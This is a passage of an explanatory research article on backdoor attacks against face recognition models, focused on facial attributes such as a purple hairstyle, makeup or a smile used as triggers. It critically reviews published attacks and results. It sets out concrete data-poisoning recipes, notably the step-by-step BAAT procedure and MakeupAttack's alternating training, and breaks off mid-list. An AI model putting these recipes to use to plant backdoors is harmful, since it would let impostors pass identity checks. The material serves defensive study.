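# Facial attributes as backdoor triggers: how a hairstyle can control a face recognition model, and why this is hard to confirm in the real world

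## Backdoors, and the difference between a pixel pattern and an attribute

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden link, created in training, between a feature of the input, called the trigger, and an output that an attacker wants. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so the usual accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. When the trigger appears, the model returns the attacker's output. In face recognition, this output, called the target class, is usually the identity of a particular person. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a model that identifies any face as Bill Gates if the picture contains a certain symbol.

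Most of the research uses triggers like that symbol, which are fixed patterns of pixels that software stamps onto an image. A smaller body of work uses properties that people have words for, such as a hairstyle, makeup or a beard. For instance, *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes classifiers that usually mistook other people for one chosen person after editing software had given those people purple hi-top haircuts. The same haircut produces quite different pixels on two different heads, which affects how an attacker plants the trigger and how a defender might find it.

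### How poisoned photographs create a backdoor

A face classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each person it knows. The highest score wins. Between the pixels and the scores sit a large number of adjustable parameters. To set them, a developer collects photographs with the right name attached to each, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the scores agree with the names as closely as possible. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as a search for the parameters θ that minimise

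Σ_i L(F_θ(x_i), z_i)

where x_i is a training image, z_i its label, F_θ(x_i) the network's output, and L the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the label. Nothing in this sum is about faces as such. Any regularity in the images that helps to predict the labels will lower the loss, whether it is the shape of someone's jaw or a mark that someone put there on purpose.

Gu and colleagues turned this into an attack. The attacker copies a random fraction of the training images, adds a small pattern to the copies, gives them a chosen label, and puts them in with the rest. Training then runs much as usual, and because the pattern predicts the new label so well, the network learns it alongside the real task. The usual example is a white square in the corner of the picture. If the attacker adds the square to photographs of many different people and labels them all "Tom", the trained model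 will identify anyone with the square as Tom.

The white square became a convention after the work of Gu and colleagues, who used a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels as triggers on handwritten digits, and a yellow square, a bomb and a flower on traffic signs. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers, includes square patches in white, black and green. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022), which deals with face recognition, includes a small white square among its triggers.

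Gu and colleagues ran 90 attacks on the digit networks, one for every way of passing off one digit as another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. The traffic-sign networks classified over 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of these networks that became active only when the trigger was present.

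### What researchers measure

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that f_θ(T(x; τ)) = y_tgt, where T is the operation that applies the trigger, τ describes the trigger and y_tgt is the target class. Photographs of the target person should be excluded because a clean model would also assign them to the target class. Some researchers add a confidence threshold, so ASRs from different papers are not always comparable. For example, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) accepts a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85.

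Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. It means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a clean model trained on the same data, because the attacker tries to keep the gap between the two small.

The poisoning rate, which is the number of altered training images divided by the total, can be misleading. In a dataset of 20 people with the same number of photographs each, a poisoning rate of 4% can mean that the attacker altered 80% of one person's pictures.

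That case arises in clean-label poisoning, where the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class. In the BadNets recipe, a photograph of Tina carries the label "Tom", and anyone who checks the labels can spot it. With clean labels, every poisoned picture labelled "Tom" does show Tom. But the network can already learn to recognise Tom from his face, so the trigger does little to lower the loss. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker, one with no control over the labels.

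### Names and embeddings

The classifier described so far does closed-set recognition, meaning that everyone it has to identify was in the training data. *SphereFace* (2017) contrasts this with open-set recognition, where the people at test time are usually not in the training data. Scores for known names can't identify new people, so the network instead turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. In the systems that Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested in *SoK*, each embedding has 512 numbers. In *LVFace* (2025), every embedding has length 1, so faces become points on a sphere, and training tries to put pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart.

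A matcher then computes the distance between two embeddings and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold. It can compare a face with one stored embedding, as when a phone checks that the user is its owner, or with a gallery of them. Before any of this, other components find the face in the picture, align it and check that it belongs to a live person.

"Open-set" has two meanings. Research on backdoors mostly uses it to mean that the people at test time were not in the training data. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and Rudd, 2017) uses it for systems that must reject people who are not enrolled in the gallery.

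Whether a system is closed-set or open-set affects how to interpret a reported attack success rate (ASR). An open-set system has no output called "Tom" for an attacker to target. Le Roux and colleagues describe a workaround in which an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger. Anyone else who wears it then gets an embedding close to the accomplice's and is accepted as that person. Most published attacks are still closed-set, and according to *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, attacks designed for that setting perform poorly on complex open-set tasks. Zhu and colleagues' hairstyle experiments used closed-set classifiers with 20 identities.

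### The formal contrast

In the simplest description, a pixel trigger adds the same pattern t to every image x:

x' = x + t

For a patch such as the white square this is slightly loose, because the patch replaces what was underneath. Le Roux and colleagues use a mask M, a grid with ones where the patch goes and zeros everywhere else. For an opaque patch their formula comes down to

x' = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ t

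where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Under the first formula the change is identical in every image, and under the second the pixels inside the patch end up identical. Either way, someone who knows t and M can write down the whole trigger, and a short program can check whether a picture contains it.

An attribute trigger applies a function:

x' = G_a(x)

Here G is an attribute editor, a generative model that changes one attribute of a photograph and is meant to leave the rest unchanged, and a is the value the attacker wants, such as a particular hairstyle. Suppose one photograph shows a bald man in profile and another shows a woman with long hair facing the camera. To give them the same haircut, the editor has to add hair to the man and remove or reshape most of the woman's. If we subtract each original from its edited version, the two differences will look nothing alike, even though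 a is the same in both edited photographs, at least to a human eye.

A trigger whose pixel changes differ from image to image is called sample-specific, but it isn't necessarily an attribute, because some sample-specific triggers mean nothing to a human viewer. For example, WaNet warps each picture very slightly, and ISSBA uses an encoder to hide a message in it. Zhu and colleagues call such triggers "content-irrelevant". When made stronger, these triggers show up as blur and ringing. A new haircut, however, can alter a large part of the picture and still leave an ordinary-looking photograph, which is the main reason Zhu and colleagues give for using attributes.

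Hairstyle is a high-order attribute, meaning it depends on the relationships among many pixels rather than on any fixed group of them. Curly hair is still curly in dimmer light or a few centimetres further to the left, even though the pixel values change. An attribute trigger is therefore a kind of feature-level trigger, defined by what the network's internal representation encodes, not by particular pixel values.

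Attributes have no agreed formal definition. Zhu and colleagues say it is difficult to give one because neither human vision nor the concept of a feature is well enough understood. Gu and colleagues' original definition of a backdoor can include attributes, because their trigger is any secret property of the input, written as a function P(x) that equals 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. One can write P down for a white square, but nobody can for a hairstyle, so in practice "has hairstyle a" means "looks like what the editor G_a produces".

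It is also unclear how well an attribute's name describes what the network has learned. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used masks and sunglasses as triggers in a four-class hair-colour task and switched their colour between black and white, while keeping the object, its position and the poisoning budget the same. The attack success rate changed significantly, so "wearing sunglasses" was at best part of the trigger.

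### From glasses to green cars

Chen and colleagues came close to attribute triggers in 2017, the same year as BadNets. Their trigger for a face recognition model, which they called a "pattern key", was a picture of glasses pasted onto training photographs. The glasses replaced the pixels beneath them except where they were transparent. With purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000 were enough for an ASR above 90%.

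In the image files, the glasses are a pixel trigger, added using the mask formula with a glasses-shaped mask. Chen and colleagues also tried real glasses that people wore. They wanted only one particular pair to work as the trigger, since their criteria for a good attack included an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% with the wrong key. That trigger is much narrower than the attribute "wears glasses".

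*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) used features already present in the images as triggers, instead of a pasted pattern. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model. Each device improves a copy on its own data and sends back the change, and a server averages the changes. The researchers simulated a malicious participant who wanted the model to label certain cars as birds. They chose three features from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) and a vertically striped wall behind the car (12). The participant trained on these pictures with the label "bird" and multiplied its update by 100 so that it would still have an effect after the averaging.

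After a single poisoned round, accuracy on the backdoor task rose to almost 100%, then declined gradually as the honest participants kept training. The test images were 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three held-out photographs per feature, so this is weak evidence about green cars in general. The attacker also had far more power than someone who can only add photographs to a dataset, and data poisoning alone failed in the same single-round setting.

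Bagdasaryan and colleagues called these semantic backdoors. Their main advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to change anything at test time, because the trigger, such as a car's green paint, is already in the scene. They argued that a pixel-pattern backdoor is weaker even than an ordinary adversarial example (an input altered to fool an unmodified model), because the attacker has to tamper with both the training and the digital image. This slightly understates BadNets, which also worked without digital editing in one test. Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. However, the result came from a single photograph, and the attack still required someone to put the note on the sign.

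A naturally occurring trigger can also activate a backdoor by accident. Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguished features of the ordinary world, such as a car's colour, from features that only the attacker can supply, such as a special hat. Hairstyles can fall anywhere between the two, and more common styles are more likely to cause accidental activation. Backdoors that use common features may also be harder to plant. The green-car backdoor held up less well than the striped-wall one, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that honest participants had more pictures resembling green cars, which overwrote the backdoor.

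In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues sort triggers into patches, blended or frequency-based patterns, semantic triggers, and transformations such as warping. Their semantic group includes clothing colour, accessories and background objects as well as facial attributes. They list Chen and colleagues' glasses under both patches and semantic triggers, which is reasonable because the glasses existed both as a pasted picture and as a physical object.

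### What it means for a hairstyle to "work"

The claim that a hairstyle works as a trigger can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In digital activation, an edited image triggers the backdoor. Software changes the hair in a photograph, and the model processes the resulting file. Zhu and colleagues' attack success rates (ASRs) measure how often this works.

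Only photographs of real people can show whether a hairstyle trigger works physically, when someone with that hair is in front of a camera. Real people have hairstyles and wear makeup, which connects attribute triggers to the physical world. *FIDA (2026)*, whose triggers are small edits to features such as eyebrow shape or makeup, appeals to this connection but also concedes that it "does not by itself establish robustness in unconstrained physical environments".

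An outsider can't show that the attribute was planted just by proving that hair affects the output, because honest data produce the same kind of link. If Tom is the only person in a dataset with a shaved head, a clean model may well be biased towards predicting Tom whenever it sees one. NIST cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless one makes additional assumptions about the attack. Such an assumption is easy to make for a white square, since nobody's face has one, but harder for a hairstyle, since plenty of people have unusual hair.

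## The hairstyle attack, step by step

The purple hi-top comes from an attack that Zhu and colleagues named BAAT, short for "backdoor attack with attribute trigger". Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) presented an early version of *BAAT* at a NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety, and *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* accepted the full paper in 2025.

BAAT is a clean-label attack, so the attacker alters only photographs of the target person. The attacker doesn't control the training code, the choice of network or the finished model. They release the dataset and wait for someone else, the victim, to train a model on it.

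### Building the poisoned dataset

Zhu and colleagues took 20 people from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, with 400 training images and 100 test images per person. If we call the target Tom, the attack goes like this:

1. The attacker chooses a hairstyle that is rare in the dataset, here a purple hi-top (tall on top and short at the sides).
2. The attacker picks 320 of Tom's 400 training photographs at random and edits them with HairCLIP, an attribute editor that accepts descriptions of hair in words. The edited photographs replace the originals and keep the label "Tom".
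3. The victim trains a classifier on the dataset in the usual way.
4. The attacker edits a photograph of someone else, say Tina, with the same editor and the same description. The classifier's output for this picture is usually "Tom".

The 20 people have 20 × 400 = 8,000 training photographs between them. The attacker alters 80% of Tom's, which is 0.8 × 400 = 320 photographs, or 320 / 8,000 = 4% of the whole set. In symbols, if D is the original dataset and D_s the selected photographs, the poisoned dataset is

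D_p = (D \ D_s) ∪ {(G_a(x), Tom) : x in D_s}

where G_a is the editor set to the chosen hairstyle. The total stays at 8,000 because the edited pictures take the place of the originals, whereas Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies. Tom's other 80 photographs still show his real hair, so the network also learns what he normally looks like.

### Why a correct label gets in the way

Clean labels make the attacker's task harder, because the network could fit all of them from people's faces without using hair at all.

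In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tried the obvious clean-label attack, stamping a small corner pattern only on images that already belonged to the target class. It failed, with an attack success rate (ASR) above 50% for only one class even at 25% poisoning.

Their explanation is that images the network already classifies well have little influence on training. The usual loss for a classifier is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label. One of Tom's photographs then pushes up the score for "Tom" with strength 1 − p. With 20 people, p starts at about 0.05, so the push is about 0.95. Once the network recognises Tom's face with p = 0.99, the push has fallen to 0.01, and the photograph has almost no further effect on training, whether or not the network has learned the hair. In BadNets, by contrast, a photograph of Tina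 is mislabelled as "Tom". The better the network recognises her face, the lower the probability it gives to "Tom", so the push stays close to 1 until the network learns the trigger.

One way around this is to poison photographs in which the target is hard to recognise. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) reports that the ASR of a clean-label attack rises when the attacker ranks the target-class images by difficulty and adds the trigger to the hardest. Turner and colleagues instead made images harder to classify, either by using a generative model to blend each one partway towards another class or by adding an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that raises the loss of a separate, already trained model. The corner pattern was then easier to learn than the image's original features.

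The second method depends on the separate model resembling the victim's. In Zhu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, perturbations computed on a VGG-16 network gave an attack success rate of 86.99% when the victim also used VGG-16 and 65.78% when the victim used ResNet-18.

BAAT instead makes the trigger stronger. A haircut can change a picture a lot without visibly damaging it, whereas WaNet and ISSBA can be strengthened only a little before the damage shows. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Zhu and colleagues doubled the strength of the clean-label version of WaNet, which raised its ASR from 13.98% to 60.02% but visibly blurred the images. Even when ISSBA was amplified eightfold, its ASR reached only 1.48%. The haircut edit also removes Tom's own hair, a feature that competes with the trigger, from 320 photographs. This may help the attack succeed, though the trigger's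 size alone could be enough.

### The theorem on sample-specific triggers

Besides correct labels, Zhu and colleagues identify a second difficulty, which is that sample-specific triggers should be harder to learn than fixed ones. Attackers still use them because fixed triggers are easier to defend against, which motivated ISSBA in *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample Specific Triggers* (2021).

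Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes the second difficulty precise for a simplified model. It replaces the neural network with kernel regression, a method that classifies a new image by comparing it with all the training images and giving more weight to the closer ones. The weight of a training image u for a new image x is

K(x, u) = exp(−c‖x − u‖²)

where ‖x − u‖ is the distance between the two images' pixel values and c is a positive constant. The model's confidence that x belongs to the target class is the share of the total weight that comes from images with the target label:

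φ(x) = [Σ_target K(x, x_i) + Σ_poisoned K(x, x'_j)] / [Σ_clean K(x, x_i) + Σ_poisoned K(x, x'_j)]

Here Σ_target runs over the clean images of the target class, and Σ_clean over the clean images of every class.

Now take two attacks that poison the same images. One adds the same pattern t to all of them, and the other adds a different pattern t_j to each. Assume also that the images are independent draws from a uniform distribution. The theorem then states that

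E[f_fixed(x̂)] − E[f_specific(x̃)] ≥ 0

where x̂ and x̃ are test images carrying the two kinds of trigger. On average, in other words, the model is at least as confident in the target class when the trigger is fixed.

If a test image and a poisoned training image both contain the pattern t, subtracting one from the other cancels t, and the distance between them is the same as before the attack. If their patterns differ, part of the pattern remains after subtraction. In the proof, this remainder counts as extra distance, which reduces the weight of the poisoned training images.

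However, a remainder doesn't always add distance. Write Δx for the difference between the two original images and Δt for the difference between their triggers. The squared distance after the attack is

‖Δx + Δt‖² = ‖Δx‖² + ‖Δt‖² + 2Δx·Δt

and the last step of the proof needs Δx·Δt to be zero or positive, which doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. A hairstyle edit is a good example of how it can be negative. Suppose Tom has dark hair and Tina has blond hair. The editor gives both of them purple hair, so wherever their hair overlaps in the two pictures, the edit cancels the difference that was there. The edited photographs can end up closer together than the originals.

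Even without this gap, the theorem would have little bearing on hair. It assumes that the trigger is added to the image, while a hairstyle edit replaces the existing hair. Kernel regression on raw pixels also treats two curly heads as different if the curls fall in different places, but a deep network doesn't have to. The theorem is better seen as an explanation of why warps and hidden messages are hard to learn. BAAT's trigger is also sample-specific, but in Zhu and colleagues' experiments it beat both fixed-pattern attacks they compared it with.

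### Rare but not abnormal

Zhu and colleagues recommend an attribute value that rarely appears in the dataset. If other people in the training set have purple hi-tops, their photographs are labelled with their own names, and each one trains the network not to associate the hairstyle with "Tom".

A hairstyle predicts the label "Tom" less reliably when more pictures of other people share it. If the dataset has 320 edited photographs of Tom with purple hair and nobody else has it, 100% of the purple-haired pictures have the label "Tom". If 80 pictures of other people (1% of the dataset) also show purple hair, the figure drops to 80%. With 320 such pictures it is 50%, and with 3,200, as might happen if the trigger were an ordinary brown haircut, it is 9%.

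Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, derive a general version of this. Let ρ be the poisoning rate, p(x) the density of clean images around a point x, and q(x) the density of triggered images there. Suppose that the clean images around x all belong to other classes. An ideal classifier trained on the mixture then gives the target class the probability

ρq(x) / [(1 − ρ)p(x) + ρq(x)]

This is close to 1 only where clean images are scarce. At a poisoning rate of 4%, triggered images have to be 24 times as dense as clean ones for it to reach 50%. Choosing a trigger that puts images in a sparse region also helps the attacker keep the model working on ordinary inputs, because few of them fall there. Wang and colleagues used the result to design small pixel changes for four standard image datasets, none of them a face recognition task, and reached an ASR above 99%.

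Their derivation explains why rarity helps, but not why BAAT works. Wang and colleagues' attacker poisons images from every class and changes the labels, so the ideal classifier is trained on triggered pictures from every class. In BAAT, the training set contains pictures of Tom with purple hair but none of Tina with purple hair. The data fit the rule "purple hair means Tom" and the rule "Tom sometimes has purple hair" equally well. Under the second rule, the network still uses Tina's face to identify her, and the attack fails. Only an experiment can show which rule a real network follows more closely.

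The requirement that the trigger be rare also depends on the attacker having an image editor. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) looks for objects in existing photographs that could serve as triggers, and its criteria are almost the reverse. It treats each kind of object as a point in a network, connects two points if the objects appear in the same pictures, and searches for the most central points. A good trigger under this method is frequent and appears alongside many other objects, because the attacker can only use pictures that already exist. HairCLIP can produce 320 images of purple hi-tops even when the dataset contains none, so a BAAT attacker can choose a style that nobody in it has.

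The rule also says that the value shouldn't be abnormal, because someone who checks the dataset should see a person with striking hair and move on. Zhu and colleagues assume that this checker doesn't know what Tom really looks like, which is plausible for an unknown person but not for a celebrity. The assumption matters more because the attack alters so much of Tom's data. Each picture looks fine on its own and has the right label, but anyone who lays out his 400 photographs side by side will see the same purple hair in 320 of them and quite different hair in the rest.

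A purple hi-top is a compromise between these demands. Some people do dye their hair purple, but a set of 20 identities is unlikely to include many of them. In a dataset with thousands of identities, more people would probably have the same style, and the attacker would have to find a rarer one or poison more photographs.

### Why the attacker chooses by hand

In many attacks, a computer designs the trigger. It starts with a pattern, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output (the gradient), makes the changes that help, and repeats this many times. Zhu and colleagues couldn't do this with hairstyles because, as they put it, attributes are discontinuous and non-differentiable, so there is no gradient to follow. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't ask the editor for a hairstyle 1% of the way from a hi-top to a bob, because no such hairstyle has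 a name.

This limitation applies more to the named attribute than to the image. Generative models take lists of numbers as input, and those numbers can change smoothly. Turner and colleagues, for instance, produced a series of images that gradually turn from a frog into a horse. An attacker could search these inputs for an effective edit, but the result might not be recognisable as a hairstyle, and it would no longer be clear what the trigger was.

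The attacker could also try hairstyles one at a time on their own model and keep the one that works best. Each trial would require a new set of edited photographs and a new training run, so this would be slow but possible.

Choosing by hand also spares the attacker from needing a separate model or guessing which network the victim will use. Turner and colleagues' perturbations lost about 21 percentage points when the guess was wrong, while BAAT's ASR was similar on the two networks that Zhu and colleagues tried.

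### How often the attack worked

Zhu and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 from scratch on the 8,000 photographs. They compared BAAT with four other attacks, using the same number of poisoned photographs for every attack. Two of the four, WaNet and ISSBA, normally change the labels, and Zhu and colleagues ran them both in their original form and in clean-label versions, marked "-C" below. The third was Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack, with black-and-white squares in the four corners. The fourth, TUAP, adds one faint pattern to every picture. *BackdoorBox*, a code library by THUYimingLi, describes TUAP as the first clean-label attack with an optimised trigger.

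| Attack | Labels | ASR, VGG-16 | ASR, ResNet-18 | Benign accuracy, VGG-16 | Benign accuracy, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 80.20% | 78.60% |
| BAAT | correct | 78.15% | 80.60% | 79.65% | 77.15% |
| TUAP | correct | 46.40% | 55.90% | 79.50% | 76.25% |
| WaNet-C | correct | 14.45% | 9.90% | 79.60% | 75.85% |
| ISSBA-C | correct | 4.70% | 4.15% | 77.05% | 73.45% |
| Label-consistent | correct | 4.55% | 4.55% | 80.00% | 77.75% |
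| WaNet | changed | 71.90% | 29.25% | 79.30% | 73.95% |
| ISSBA | changed | 9.15% | 8.75% | 75.85% | 71.05% |

BAAT had the highest attack success rate on both networks, even compared with the attacks that changed the labels. It lowered benign accuracy by 0.55 percentage points on VGG-16 and 1.45 on ResNet-18.

The lowest ASRs in the table are probably effectively zero. Every ASR is a multiple of 0.05 percentage points, which fits a calculation over all 2,000 test photographs but not over the 1,900 that show people other than Tom. The label-consistent attack's 4.55% would then be 91 photographs, about the number expected if the model simply recognised Tom in most of his own 100 pictures. Excluding Tom's photographs, and assuming the model identified him in all of them, would lower BAAT's results slightly, to 77.0% and 79.6%, without changing the conclusion.

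A more serious problem is that some of the rival attacks did badly for reasons unrelated to clean labels. ISSBA reached only about 9% even when Zhu and colleagues changed the labels, so the failure of its clean-label version isn't evidence that clean labels make an attack harder. *Mask-Guided Hybrid Triggers for Robust Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 100% for the label-consistent attack on CelebA, another face dataset, after poisoning about 10% of the target class. That study sorted the pictures by makeup, mouth and smile instead of by person, which is a different task, but the contrast with the 4.55% in the table suggests that the attack depends heavily on its settings. TUAP is the most informative comparison in the table, and BAAT beat it by 25 to 32 points.

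There is also no figure for how often an unpoisoned model labels people as Tom when their photographs are edited to give them purple hair. With 20 possible answers, chance alone would give about 5%, so such mistakes are unlikely to account for much of BAAT's 80%, but the control would have been easy to run.

Even without an attack, these classifiers misidentified about one in five ordinary photographs. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, a network that is poor at recognising Tom's face should rely more on his hair, so a better face recogniser might be harder to attack. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, found some evidence for the opposite when they attacked six kinds of network with a faint checkerboard pattern. The networks that were better at the ordinary task tended to learn the trigger better too. The most accurate, DenseNet-121, had an ASR of 98.83%, and the least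 accurate, ViT-Small, had 35.77%. The trigger in *Checkerboard* was a fixed pattern on small images of objects, so it is unclear which tendency would be stronger for hair.

### Changing the hairstyle, the person and the dose

Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack on ResNet-18 with two haircuts and two hair colours. The second haircut was a jewfro, a full, rounded head of curls.

| | Purple | Green |
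|---|---|---|
| Hi-top | 80.60% | 86.60% |
| Jewfro | 74.05% | 81.55% |

Benign accuracy stayed between 76.90% and 77.15%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method works with arbitrary triggers of the attacker's choice, which is a lot to infer from four hairstyles, all in colours that human hair doesn't naturally have. Green scored higher than purple by 6.0 points for the hi-top and 7.5 for the jewfro, while the hi-top scored higher than the jewfro by 6.55 points in purple and 5.05 in green. Colour therefore made about as much difference as cut, and the network may have learned "brightly coloured hair" more than any particular style. Testing a brown hi-top would help separate the effects of colour and cut. Testing a common haircut would check the advice about rarity, which Zhu and colleagues argue for without making that comparison.

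The choice of target person mattered nearly as much. With the purple hi-top and four different targets, the ASR ranged from 78.10% to 88.80%.

The ASR also rose with the poisoning rate, while benign accuracy fell slowly. Zhu and colleagues report that BAAT's ASR exceeded 50% when they poisoned "only" 60% of the target's photographs, which is 240 pictures or 3% of the dataset. But an attacker would then need control over most of the target's pictures in the dataset. This would be easy for someone who supplies their own pictures, but much harder for someone who hopes that a web crawler will pick up a few edited ones.

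Smaller doses can work in other settings. Yang and colleagues ran BAAT as a baseline on four datasets and averaged the results over five runs:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of the target class | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 34.99% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 37.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 83.30% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 40% | 93.40% |

Only CelebA-8 consists of faces, and its eight classes are combinations of heavy makeup, an open mouth and a smile. Its target class contains 46,088 photographs of many different people, so the trigger doesn't have to compete with one person's face as it does in BAAT's original task. That class also makes up 28% of the dataset, so even an unpoisoned model might assign some edited pictures to it. Yang and colleagues did test unpoisoned models, but with their own checkerboard pattern. The 37% is therefore hard to interpret, and we can't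 use it to work out how few photographs of Tom would be enough.

Photographs of objects have no hairstyle, so Zhu and colleagues used an image style as the attribute. They took 100 classes from ImageNet and made 80% of the images in one class look like oil paintings. The ASR was 66.44% on VGG-16 and 59.28% on ResNet-18, compared with 16.28% and 19.06% for TUAP. Benign accuracy rose by 1.36 and 2.64 points, perhaps because the altered images added variety to the training data. Pang and colleagues found no such gain when they tested the style version on CIFAR-10. BAAT's ASR was 97.16%, but its benign accuracy was 88.22%, the lowest of the eight attacks they compared.

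### What the attacker does at test time

HairCLIP made the purple hair in both Tom's training photographs and the test photographs, so all the hairstyle results are for digital activation.

To use the backdoor, an attacker runs a photograph of Tina through the same editor that produced the poisoned training images, and the model identifies the edited picture as Tom. Tina has never had the haircut it shows. The attacker needs her photograph as a file and a way to submit the edited file to the model. They chose the trigger before training began, so they don't have to query the model or search for the right change, as someone building an adversarial example would. Editing is also quick, taking about 57 milliseconds per picture on a consumer graphics card in the ImageNet version.

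## Other attributes used as triggers: makeup, expressions, facial hair and image style

Zhu and colleagues assumed that BAAT's attacker can do little, and so needs a conspicuous trigger. Other researchers have used less conspicuous attributes, such as makeup or a smile, and many report higher attack success rates (ASRs). But they usually also assume a more powerful attacker, who can put false labels on pictures or even run the whole training process.

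### Filters and facial expressions

In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) tested two kinds of trigger, changes made to a face by software and expressions that people make themselves. In their scenario, the attacker is an outside company that the victim pays to train a face recogniser. The company attacks only by poisoning the training data. As in BadNets, it labels pictures containing the trigger with the target's name.

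The software was FaceApp, a popular phone app with filters that make a face look older, younger, made-up or smiling. The researchers applied four filters by hand to photographs of ten celebrities from VGGFace2. Each filter changed 78% to 88% of the picture. The attack was "one-to-one", meaning that the filter was meant to work only for the attacker, who might want to pass as someone else on a dating website.

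| Filter | ASR, 10% poisoned | ASR, 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Old age | 69.99% | 85.00% |
| Young age | 66.67% | 94.73% |
| Makeup | 58.33% | 68.42% |
| Smile | 81.81% | 89.47% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 90%. The ASRs are less precise than they look, because each probably comes from a test on only 10 to 20 pictures (94.73% is 18 out of 19, and 58.33% is 7 out of 12). Makeup had the lowest ASR at both poisoning rates, but a different set of test pictures could easily change the order of the other three.

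For the expressions, Sarkar and colleagues imagined an automated border gate, where travellers have to take off hats and glasses but can still move their faces. They used ten people from CelebA, whose photographs are labelled for smiles, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and slightly open mouths. This time the trigger was meant to work for anyone. The attacker didn't need an image editor, because the expressions were real, but was limited to existing photographs, of which CelebA has at most 35 per person.

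| Expression | ASR, 33% poisoned | ASR, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 70% | 90% |
| Arched eyebrows | 40% | 70% |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% | 60% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% | 80% |

Each ASR comes from ten test pictures. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, so we can't tell from these results which expression works best. The attacker had 20 poisoned pictures and about 20 genuine ones of the target, so the "50%" poisoning rate seems to be the share of pictures with the target's name that were poisoned. The poisoned pictures would make up about 9% of the whole training set.

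Sarkar and colleagues' attacker followed the advice that a trigger should be rare by training on expressionless photographs of everybody, so that smiling pictures appeared only under the target's name. This made the smile as good a predictor as the purple hi-top was in BAAT's training set. But smiles are common outside the training set, and at a border any traveller who smiled could set off the backdoor. The benign accuracy of 94% doesn't reflect this problem if the clean test photographs were also expressionless, as the setup implies.

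Better evidence about rarity comes from a different task, deciding whether a picture of a face is real or computer-generated. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked models that do this in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* Their attacker knows nothing about the model and can't see the original training data, but can add pictures to it. The attacker adds generated faces with unusually wide smiles, falsely labelled "real".

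Han and colleagues measured a smile by dividing the area of the mouth by the area of the face. For most ordinary pictures in their dataset, this ratio was between 0 and 0.025. The ASR rose as the attacker pushed the smile further above this range, and so did accuracy on ordinary pictures. The attacker can also make the faces look very young, because a combination of two unusual attributes is rarer than either one alone. The method reached an ASR above 99% with less than 3% of the data poisoned.

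This result supports Zhu and colleagues' untested advice about rarity, but a wider smile also changes the picture more. The attacker's task is easier too, because the model has only two possible answers and the trigger doesn't have to override a familiar person's face.

Han and colleagues also used an automated search to choose a trigger. They trained a substitute detector and followed its gradient through the numbers that control the face generator, which avoids the problem that named hairstyles have no gradient. The search produced a rough skin texture, which people can see but an attacker probably wouldn't think of.

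### Makeup refined in rounds

*MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) used a generative model to copy makeup from a reference photograph onto another face. *From Detection to Correction* (2025), a paper on defences, illustrates the attack with a face recognition model that correctly identifies James Bond without the makeup but misidentifies him as Donald Trump when he wears it.

The attack trains the makeup generator and the face recogniser in turns:

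1. The attacker trains the generator on about 2,700 photographs of people with makeup and 1,100 of people without.
2. The attacker uses it to put makeup on a tenth of the recogniser's training photographs and labels them with the target's name. There are 16 reference photographs, and each face gets its makeup from the one that a statistical measure of similarity selects.
3. The recogniser trains for 150 epochs (passes through the training data).
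4. The attacker takes the half-trained recogniser and uses it to adjust the generator, so that faces with the makeup produce a representation closer to the target's.
5. The attacker replaces the poisoned pictures with new ones from the adjusted generator, and the recogniser trains for another 150 epochs.

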